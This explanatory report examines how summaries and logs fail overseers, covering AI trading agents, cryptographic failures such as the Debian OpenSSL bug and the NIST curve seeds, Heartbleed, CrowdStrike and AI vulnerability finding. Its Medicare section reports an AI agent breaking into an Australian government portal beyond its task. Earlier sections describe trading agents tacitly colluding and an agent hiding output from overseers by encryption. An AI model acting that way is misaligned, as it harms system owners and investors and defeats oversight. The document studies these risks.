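Trading firms have so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, Breeden took much the same view of current use in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but added that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added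 that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

Correlated behaviour is a particular concern because markets normally benefit from averaging. Suppose N traders each misjudge a share's value by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

If traders' errors are independent, the error in the average of 100 traders' estimates is a tenth of one trader's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it is about half of one trader's, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that share training data or run the same underlying model, arguing that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with shared ones. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor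 of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

A firm's supervisor can't see the risk of herding in the summary or even the complete log of the firm's own agent, because herding depends on what other firms' agents would do in the same situation. The Bank of England is therefore running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

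Trading programs can also learn to avoid competing with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset. Each speculator is a program that learns by trial and error which trades earn the most. If they all trade aggressively, their orders quickly push the price towards its true value and little profit remains. The programs instead learned to hold back, and kept earning more than they would under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

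The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In some conditions, each program learned that trading aggressively would provoke the others to do the same, wiping out the gain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains that this happens only when prices aren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage isn't too large. In other conditions, the programs all learned the same overcautious habit, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". This habit persisted even in efficient markets.

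Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs can't collude without agreement or intent. That may well matter in court, but other investors get less informative prices either way. The evidence is in the profits and prices over many trades. An overseer who searched the programs' messages for a conspiracy would find nothing, and each cautious order would look sensible. These results come from simulations and don't show how common such behaviour is in real markets. Newer Wharton research, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), suggests that AI speculators could also coordinate at the expense of investors who follow price trends.

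Regulators disagree more about how much a human supervisor can do than about the danger. In a 2024 speech reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall said that managers must understand a trading algorithm more deeply than a "simplified first-order interpretation", and must also have stop limits and a kill switch. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically be involved in every action an agent takes. She suggests exploring safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These safeguards would need careful design, because stopping every AI trader at once would remove buyers as well as sellers, and in 2010 the market lacked buyers.

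## Cryptography: when one bit changes everything

Exchanges can limit a crash because they can see prices falling. In cryptography, by contrast, a key that an attacker could guess in minutes looks exactly like one that nobody could guess in the lifetime of the universe. This is a side effect of what makes good ciphers secure.

### One bit in, half the bits out

A *cipher* scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. A *hash function* needs no key and turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Designers want both to show the *avalanche effect*, where flipping any one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output.

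SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, which people usually write as 64 symbols, each standing for four bits. A computer stores the characters "0" and "1" as 00110000 and 00110001, which differ only in the last bit. Their hashes are

5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9

6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b

These differ in 125 of the 256 bits. Two unrelated random strings would differ in 128 on average, give or take about eight. Changing half the bits hides more than changing all of them would, because anyone could undo a complete change by flipping every bit back.

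The effect builds up in rounds. AES, the most widely used cipher, arranges 16 bytes of the message in a four-by-four grid. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways, mixes the bytes within each column, and adds part of the key. If one byte of the message changes, the first round spreads the change to the four bytes of one column. The next round shifts those four bytes into four different columns and mixes each column, so all 16 bytes change. With a 128-bit key, AES runs ten rounds.

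A computer carries out every step of a hash function exactly, so the same input always gives the same output, even though the process looks like chaos. That makes a hash useful for checking copies. A script that compared hashes could have found the server that Knight Capital's technician missed. Two different files can share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

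A hash is therefore a very short summary that in practice reflects every change. However, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment alters it as much as breaking a login check does. An overseer can use a hash to confirm that a program is the approved version, but not to judge whether it should have been approved.

### Information that nobody can feasibly extract

A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random key into a much longer string that no feasible calculation can tell apart from coin tosses. Let G(k) be the string it makes from the key k, let r be a truly random string of the same length, and let D be any efficient program that reads a string and answers 0 or 1. The generator is pseudorandom if

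|P(D(G(k)) = 1) − P(D(r) = 1)|

is negligibly small for every such D.

Suppose the key has 128 bits and the output has a million. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, so the output almost certainly identifies the key. Someone could find the key by trying keys until one reproduced the string, but at a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years.

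Unlike a weather forecaster, who lacks precise measurements, someone who sees this string has every bit of it but is stopped by the amount of calculation required. Anyone who holds the key can regenerate the whole string in a fraction of a second. Encryption, unlike chaos, can therefore hide from an overseer what an AI with the key reads easily. If an agent encrypts a file, a log can record every byte of the result, but an overseer without the key learns little beyond the file's length. Theorists have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can feasibly detect some hidden flaws in trained models.

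The computational limit is also less secure than the physical one, because a cipher resists attack only until someone finds a better method. In many *public-key* schemes, which pair a published key with a secret one, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem. But Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard that problem is remains an open question.

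AI has started to test such assumptions. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two results that Anthropic published in July 2026 from its model Claude Mythos. One is an attack on the signature scheme HAWK. The other improves on earlier attacks against AES with some of its rounds removed, which cryptographers use to judge the full cipher's security margin.

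### Two identical lines in Debian

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers maintain, and many of its programs generate their keys with a software library called OpenSSL. In 2006 a Debian maintainer wanted to get rid of some warnings that made it harder to debug other software. Tools that search for programming mistakes issued these warnings because OpenSSL was reading memory before any program had written to it.

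The maintainer disabled two lines that, according to Debian's account of the fault, were identical but did different things. One mixed whatever was in memory into OpenSSL's pool of randomness. OpenSSL didn't depend on this, so removing it was harmless. The other, in a different function, added the real randomness that the program had gathered to the pool.

Without that line, OpenSSL's random numbers depended only on the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program, which could take 32,767 values. The same ID gave different results on each of three processor families, so there were 98,301 possible streams of random numbers. Keys still had their full length and looked as random as before, because the avalanche effect makes the keys from process 4,000 and process 4,001 look unrelated. But for any common type and length of key, Debian could list the possible weak keys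 and give users a program to check their own against the list.

The maintainer raised the change with OpenSSL's developers, and nobody objected. Debian mostly blames confusion about which mailing list was the right place to ask, followed by misleading answers. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) shows that the harmless line also had a comment saying one of the tools complained about it. "Remove two lines that cause memory warnings" would have been a true summary of the edit. Reading both lines would have helped little because their text was the same, so the reviewer had to work out where the data came from in each function.

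Debian distributed the faulty version from 17 September 2006 and disclosed the problem on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months later. The official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), credits Luciano Bello with the discovery but doesn't explain how he made it.

Comparing keys from many machines would have exposed the fault without anyone reading the code, though testing a single key would have found nothing. If all the process IDs were equally likely, about 214 keys of the same type and length, from the same kind of processor, would have had an even chance of including a matching pair. With 128 bits of real randomness, the same chance would require about 2 × 10¹⁹ keys.

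Correcting the code didn't repair the keys that people had already made and sometimes copied to other systems. Weimer strongly recommended replacing them all. A properly made key for a signature scheme called DSA could also be compromised if its owner had used it even once on an affected machine. Each DSA signature uses a fresh secret random number, and someone who guesses that number can work out the key.

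### The unexplained seeds

Some of the numbers that cryptography depends on are public. In *elliptic-curve cryptography*, everyone uses an agreed equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b,

with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do at twelve. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Adding a point to itself a secret number of times is quick, but finding that number from the result should be infeasible.

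In 2000 NIST, the American standards institute, published a set of curves that came to protect much of the web. A hash of a 160-bit *seed* determined each curve's coefficient b. The seed for P-256, the most popular curve, begins C49D3608. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the seeds without explanation.

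The hash prevented the NSA from choosing b directly, but the agency could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness only it knew about. If one curve in a billion had the weakness, this would take about a billion attempts, and the successful seed would look like any other. The suspicion had some basis, since the NSA did insert a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

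Most practitioners doubted that the NSA had done the same with the curves. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda cites Koblitz and Menezes's argument that, to find a weak curve by trying seeds, the NSA would have needed a weakness shared by a very large class of curves. They consider it implausible that outside researchers would have missed such a class for 25 years. Valsorda also finds the Dual_EC_DRBG case reassuring, because experts noticed its strange design immediately.

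According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made the seeds by hashing a joke such as "Jerry deserves a raise." He later forgot the exact words, and no phrase he tried gave the right result. He died in early 2023. Later that year, Valsorda and other engineers offered $12,288 to whoever found the original inputs, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity.

The story turned out to be wrong. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic claimed the prize after an internal version of Claude worked out the answer. The NSA's program had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which it started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time, tried them as a seed, and moved on if they didn't give a valid curve. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

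In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing his own version of the program to verify this, and lists the clock reading behind each of the five curves. A match is very unlikely to be luck. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second would generate around 6 × 10¹¹ strings. The chance that any of them matched a given 160-bit seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶.

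The finding also limits how much choice the NSA had. Valsorda supposes the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed proposal for how the NSA could have rigged the curves, by Bernstein and Lange, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. The NSA could still have found a weakness shared by one curve in a million, so the case against a backdoor also depends on Koblitz and Menezes's argument that researchers would have found a weakness that common.

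The program should have produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda found no good reason for the gaps, though he allows for them in his estimate. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that nobody has explained most of the base points either, which are the standard starting points on the curves.

### Checking where a number came from

Even an expert could not have judged the seeds by looking at them. But once Anthropic had a proposed recipe, anyone could run it and compare the results. An AI agent that has to choose an arbitrary constant can likewise record the program and inputs it used, so that an overseer can run them again.

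A matching result isn't enough, because an agent could try a million reasonable-looking recipes and report only the one it liked. The overseer also has to estimate how many other choices were possible, as Valsorda did. Cryptographers call a design *rigid* if its stated goals leave little room for choice. Valsorda thinks people overrate rigidity, because they can argue rationally for many different designs.

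A secret key must be hard for other people to reproduce. A clock reading was a good starting point for a public constant, but it would be unsafe for a key because an attacker could try every second of the year. The Debian keys failed because other people could reproduce them. For a key, an overseer has to check the program that generates it and the source of its randomness.

A clean origin also doesn't prove that a curve is strong. In October 2026 Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum* cryptography, which uses different mathematical problems and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to American agencies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the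 security of some systems in use, but these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The agencies did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the two largest NIST ones, but still allowed RSA, an older public-key scheme, as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA had already recommended the same alternatives and might have issued the same list without any new attack.

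*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, AI companies confirmed that there were flaws and were working with the government on them, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Old messages are at risk as well as new ones. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

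If Valsorda's reading is right, P-256 had a weakness that nobody planted. Tracing a number's origin can detect deliberate tampering but not a flaw its designers didn't know about.

### The ideal secure channel

Cryptographers don't always reason about individual bits, even though each one can matter. In *Abstraction in Cryptography*, Maurer argues that the field should state its definitions and theorems at the highest possible level of abstraction, leaving out irrelevant details, as algebra does. He observes that the highest achievable level, once identified, often appears natural and stable. This is close to what Wentworth expects of good abstractions in general.

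One such abstraction is the *ideal secure channel*, which delivers messages between two people unchanged. An eavesdropper learns nothing about a message except its length. Someone who designs a banking app can assume the channel exists and ignore the cipher used to build it.

Cryptographers justify this by comparing the real system with an ideal one, in which the eavesdropper receives a random string of the right length instead of the encrypted message. If no feasible calculation can tell the two apart, the encrypted message is no more useful to the eavesdropper than the random string, which contains nothing about the original message. Cryptographers then prove that any program that could tell them apart would also break the underlying cipher or solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. They use a similar comparison for attempts to alter the message in transit.

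They can also bound the error. If no efficient program can distinguish one real message from the ideal version with an advantage greater than ε, then the advantage for n messages is at most nε. With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the advantage for a million messages is at most about one in 10¹⁸.

The description "an encrypted message of 400 bytes" meets the test for a safe summary from the start of this report, at least for questions about what an eavesdropper can find out, because it omits nothing the eavesdropper could exploit. This is partly due to the avalanche effect. A good cipher spreads every bit of the message and key across the whole output, so no particular bit of the output is useful to an outsider.

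The summary is reliable only if the assumptions behind the proof are true. One assumption is that the mathematical problem is hard. No one has proved this, and the events of December 2026 may have undermined it for some curves. Cryptographers rely on it because many capable people have tried publicly to solve the problem and failed. Another assumption is that the key is random. In Debian it wasn't, so users lost their protection even though the mathematics was sound. A third is that the software does what the proof describes. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL fault covered in the next section, violated this assumption. Researchers have used machine-checked proofs to show that the assumption holds for parts of the messaging system Signal.

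Even a perfectly secure channel protects only against outsiders. If an AI agent is the sender, the summary "the agent sent a report over a secure channel" may cover everything an eavesdropper could learn, but it leaves out what the agent wrote. To read the report, an overseer needs the key or a copy from before the agent encrypted it.

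## Software faults and exploit chains

A fault in the program that implements a secure channel can leave its users unprotected. Software spreads faults widely because it is copied exactly, as an earlier section described, and because millions of machines run the same program. A burglar would have to study the faulty locks of a hundred locksmiths one by one, but would need to study a factory's faulty lock only once to open a hundred million copies of it.

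The components of a large program pass data to one another, and most accept what they receive without checking it again, because repeating every check would slow the program down. In Debian, many programs relied on OpenSSL for the random numbers used to make their keys, so one missing line weakened the keys made by all of them.

### A missing length check

OpenSSL also encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature called a heartbeat, which lets two computers check that the connection between them still works. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

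OpenSSL used a message's stated length without comparing it with the real one. If a message of a few letters had a stated length of thousands, the reply contained those few letters and then whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2014) calls this fault, known as Heartbleed, a "surprisingly small bug". The code lacked only a bounds check, a test that a program stays within the data it is supposed to read. Conscientious administrators were especially exposed, because security professionals had been urging people to install recent versions.

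Another OpenSSL developer reviewed the heartbeat code before accepting it and didn't notice the problem. After that, anyone could read the code, but the fault remained for two years. It was harder to spot than a wrong character because a reader had to notice that a line was missing from code that otherwise looked normal. Neel Mehta of Google reported the fault, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014, according to the security writer Troy Hunt.

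Watching the servers wouldn't have helped much either, since they kept working and reading their memory left nothing unusual in the logs. Engineers at the security firm Codenomicon attacked their own servers as a test and found it easy. They explain in *The Heartbleed Bug* that they then treated their secret keys as possibly compromised, in case someone else had already attacked the servers. Other operators did the same, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubted that the internet could revoke half a million certificates, the documents used to authenticate websites' keys.

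Schneier also asked whether someone had left out the check on purpose. He guessed it was an accident but had no proof. The programmer who wrote the code said it was a mistake, and there is no good reason to doubt this, but the code would have looked the same either way.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The faulty update that crashed millions of machines on 19 July 2024 also involved a missing bounds check, but its effects were obvious. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code.

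In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of file with 21 fields, but the code that supplied values to compare with those fields supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for five months because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon did not read the missing value. The file sent out on 19 July required a specific match in that field. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and crashed Windows. Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD* reports that the fault affected about 8.5 million machines, with serious effects on airlines, hospitals and supermarkets.

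CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test had succeeded, and several earlier files of the same type had worked. A separate program approved the new file because it was also built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. A supervisor who read "passed validation, and earlier files of this type work" would have read an accurate summary, but all the favourable evidence either came from cases in which the 21st field didn't matter or relied on that same assumption.

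CrowdStrike has since added the missing bounds check and a test that counts the fields. It also releases these files in stages, first to a small group of machines and then, after a waiting period, to larger groups. If the first group had been one per cent of the 8.5 million affected machines, the fault would have disabled 85,000, and the company could have stopped the release without knowing anything about the 21st field. Staged release works when a fault does visible damage quickly, so it would not have helped with Heartbleed.

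### Flaws that are minor alone

CrowdStrike blames the crash on a "confluence" of three problems: the mismatch in the number of values, the missing bounds check, and the lack of a test for a specific value in the last field. None of them alone would have crashed a computer. If Falcon had supplied all 21 values, for instance, the missing check would have had no effect that day.

That combination came about by accident, but attackers look for combinations deliberately. In an *exploit chain*, several software flaws that are each minor alone together allow a serious breach. Flaws often seem minor because something else limits the damage. Suppose an inspector finds that the lobby door of an office building doesn't lock, and rates this as minor because visitors still can't get through the stairwell door. Another inspector finds that the stairwell door doesn't lock, and rates that as minor because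 only people who get through the lobby can reach it. Both ratings are reasonable, but each depends on the other door being locked, and since neither door locks, anyone can walk in.

Software teams usually rate flaws one at a time as well. The most widely used scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Its guidance also allows analysts to score a chain of flaws, but they first have to notice that the flaws connect.

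A list of flaws with their scores therefore fails the test for a safe summary given at the start of this report. Two programs might each have three flaws with a score of 3, so their lists would be identical. In one program, the flaws are in unrelated parts and the worst result is a nuisance. In the other, an attacker can use each flaw to reach the next, and the result is a breach. A supervisor can't solve this by adding up the scores or looking at the highest one, because the scores contain no information about how the flaws connect.

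Checking every combination of minor flaws soon becomes impractical. A hundred flaws form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, but a reviewer can't identify the dangerous ones without knowing how the program's parts interact.

Adding more barriers protects less against attackers than against random accidents. If three barriers each stop 99 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. That would be a fair estimate for accidents, but an attacker who knows one flaw in each barrier gets through every time, on every machine with the same software.

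Repairing any one link usually breaks an exploit chain, so a team that routinely repairs minor flaws will break some chains it never knew about. Easy repairs are therefore worth more than the flaws' individual severity scores imply.

AI systems have become good at linking the steps of an attack. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company. But it weakens the assumption that a long chain is too laborious for anyone to complete.

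### How many flaws AI systems find

At first, AI mostly gave software maintainers more bad security reports to reject. Firefox engineers recall in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that just months earlier, AI-written reports were best known as "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce a plausible report in moments, but a maintainer needed far longer to show that it was wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, ended its rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had turned out to be real.

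Results improved quickly when people who understood the tools did the searching. Early in 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks examining Firefox with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla treated 22 of them as security flaws and rated 14 of those high severity. The other 90 were ordinary bugs, and Mozilla fixed most of those too.

Mozilla then used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 previously unknown security flaws, some up to 20 years old, which it fixed in Firefox 150. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April 2026, compared with 76 in March, which was itself a record. Mozilla's own staff and tools found another 111 of the April issues, about a third of them with Mythos. Mythos therefore helped find roughly 308 of the 423, or 73 per cent.

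Mozilla's maintainers confirmed and repaired all of these flaws, but the total doesn't include the false alarms they had to reject. Mozilla reduced the work of checking false alarms by having the AI write and run a test case for each suspected flaw. A working demonstration lets an engineer confirm that something is wrong without following the AI's reasoning, but if the AI fails to produce one, the code may still be faulty. Proofs that code is free of certain kinds of flaw, which a later section covers, are meant to fill that gap.

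The severity of the 271 flaws is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official notice for Firefox 150 listed a little over 40 catalogued vulnerabilities and credited only three to Claude. It infers that many of the rest were probably less severe. That is possible, but the count is weak evidence because Mozilla often groups many bugs found by its own staff under one catalogue entry. Someone who read only the notice would have had little idea how much the AI had found. Even if many of the flaws were minor, they could still have been part of an exploit chain.

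### Defenders and attackers

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". Mozilla's statement that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271 flaws supports this view. If so, AI hasn't revealed an endless supply of flaws beyond human understanding, and a thorough search might eventually find most of the flaws that exist. Defenders can search code before they release it, and Mozilla plans to have its system check every new change. Exact copying also helps defenders, since one repair reaches every browser that installs the update.

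But attackers can use similar tools. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned in October 2026 that hackers, including some working for governments, were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80 per cent. Better detection may explain part of that rise, so attacks may not have increased by the same amount.

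There is more direct evidence that AI has become better at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Anthropic tested whether its models could write working attacks for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The second result greatly weakens the argument, which the first supported, that AI helps defenders more because flaws are much easier to find than to exploit.

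Who benefits when AI finds software flaws probably depends on how quickly defenders can repair their machines. Mozilla has the source code, a skilled team and a way to update browsers automatically. A hospital with old equipment may have none of these. Schneier raised this problem during Heartbleed, when he asked about cheap devices running OpenSSL that nobody could update. When AI finds a flaw in such a device, an attacker gains far more than the owner.

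Even well-equipped defenders have to balance speed against caution. A published patch can help attackers work out the flaw it fixes, which is a reason to install it everywhere at once. But a faulty update installed that way can crash many machines, as CrowdStrike's did. Releasing patches in stages limits the damage from a bad one but leaves the machines in later groups exposed for longer, and that delay becomes more dangerous as AI shortens the time between a patch and an attack.

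### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a government system while researching medical spending for OpenAI. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The best account of the incident is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

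The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data, and the people responsible were slow to find out.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
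|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Security staff at the agency find the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw. |
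| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident. |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public. |

Until the briefing on 22 September, the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done, according to a minister quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

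OpenAI said in its email that the agent had run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent had also read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effects "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody had compromised the system in any way. That is hard to reconcile with an outsider running instructions on the server and leaving a file there, though the harm seems to have been small.

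A one-line description of the task, such as "research medical spending using Australian government sources", would have been accurate but would have omitted the break-in. OpenAI's records contained enough to identify it, and its staff eventually did so by going back through them. With billions of runs to review, they were weeks too late to stop anything. The portal's owner also missed it, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies hadn't detected the breach.

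OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for the company's handling of it. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but didn't release the findings behind them, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. One recommendation is to consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time.

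A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, and up to 54 of those passed before its security team recorded the incident.

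## Genomes: why a sequence cannot be judged by reading it

Biologists can read every letter of a genome, an organism's complete DNA, and still not know what changing one letter will do to the body. A patient engineer can work out what one character of code does because people designed the programming language and wrote down its rules, but biologists have no such rules for the cell.

### One letter in the gene for haemoglobin

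Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Most adult haemoglobin consists of two alpha chains and two beta chains, each a string of smaller units called amino acids. The beta-chain gene specifies each amino acid with a group of three DNA letters, called a *codon*. The codon for the sixth amino acid is normally GAG, which specifies glutamic acid. In sickle-cell anaemia, the most common form of sickle-cell disease, both copies of the gene have GTG instead, which specifies valine.

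Glutamic acid mixes well with water, but valine repels it, and the review *Genetic Determinants of Wound Healing* explains that this creates a water-repelling patch on the protein's surface. Once the haemoglobin has released its oxygen, these patches make the molecules join into long, stiff fibres, which bend the cell into a rigid sickle shape. The bent cells break apart early, causing anaemia, and block small blood vessels, so the tissue beyond the blockage runs short of oxygen. According to *Beyond the Definitions of the Phenotypic Complications of Sickle Cell Disease*, the hallmark of the illness is repeated attacks of severe pain.

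The letter has such a large effect because the body copies it almost perfectly into nearly every cell and then uses it to make haemoglobin. A single red blood cell contains about 270 million haemoglobin molecules.

Other changes to the same codon have very different results. Each alternative below differs from GAG by one letter.

| Codon | What it specifies | Effect when both copies of the gene have it |
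|---|---|---|
| GAG | Glutamic acid | None (the usual form) |
| GAA | Glutamic acid | None, because the protein is the same |
| GCG | Alanine | Little or no illness |
| AAG | Lysine | Usually mild anaemia |
| GTG | Valine | Sickle-cell anaemia |
| TAG | Stop here | Severe anaemia, because cells can't make a complete beta chain |

Anyone with a chart of the genetic code can fill in the middle column in seconds, but researchers filled in the right-hand column mostly by examining patients. James Herrick, an American doctor, described sickle-shaped cells in a patient's blood in 1910. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced the disease to haemoglobin in 1949, and Vernon Ingram identified the altered amino acid several years later. Tracing the illness to its cause took nearly half a century, and nobody could have predicted the illness from the letter.

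### Why most changes do little

A typical person's genome differs from the standard reference genome in four to five million places, and most of these differences, unlike the sickle-cell mutation, have no noticeable effect. One reason is that only one or two per cent of human DNA specifies proteins. Even there, several codons can specify the same amino acid, as GAG and GAA do, and many positions in a protein work about equally well with any of several similar amino acids. People also have two copies of most genes, so a good copy can often make up for a faulty one.

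A *missense variant* is a one-letter change that replaces one amino acid with another. *Leveraging protein structural information to improve variant effect prediction* puts the number of possible missense variants in the human genome at 70 million. Researchers have seen about 9 million of them in people, and clinicians have linked only about 0.1 per cent to a definite outcome. The vast majority seem to do little or no harm.

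A reviewer who approved every missense variant without reading it would therefore usually be right, but that record would be almost no evidence of whether the reviewer could spot another harmful variant like GTG.

### Effects that do not add up

Even if we knew what each genetic change does alone, we still wouldn't know what several do together. People with one sickle copy and one ordinary copy of the beta-globin gene usually have no symptoms and have some protection against severe malaria. Two sickle copies cause a serious disease, which isn't twice the effect of one.

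Changes in different genes can interact too. Before birth, babies make a different kind of haemoglobin, which has no beta chains and doesn't join the fibres. Production normally falls to a trace in infancy, but some people inherit a change that keeps it going. This change makes almost no difference to the health of someone with ordinary beta chains, but it can prevent most of the symptoms in someone with sickle-cell anaemia. Casgevy, a treatment that British and American regulators approved in 2023, relies on this interaction. Doctors edit the patient's blood stem cells to restart production of the fetal form and leave the sickle letter as it is. The edit is on a different chromosome from the beta-globin gene, so a person reading both sequences would have no obvious reason to connect them.

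Interactions like these are one reason people with the same sickle mutation can have very different illnesses. *Sickle Cell Disease in the Post Genomic Era* describes the condition as a single-gene disease whose course depends on many genes. Complications also vary by age and country, and in the same patient over time, so the genome is only part of the explanation.

Interactions are common within a single protein as well, often because proteins have a safety margin. A protein has to stay folded to work. Let m be the energy that holds it in its folded shape, measured in units of the thermal energy that shakes it apart. The share of copies that are folded at any moment is

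1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

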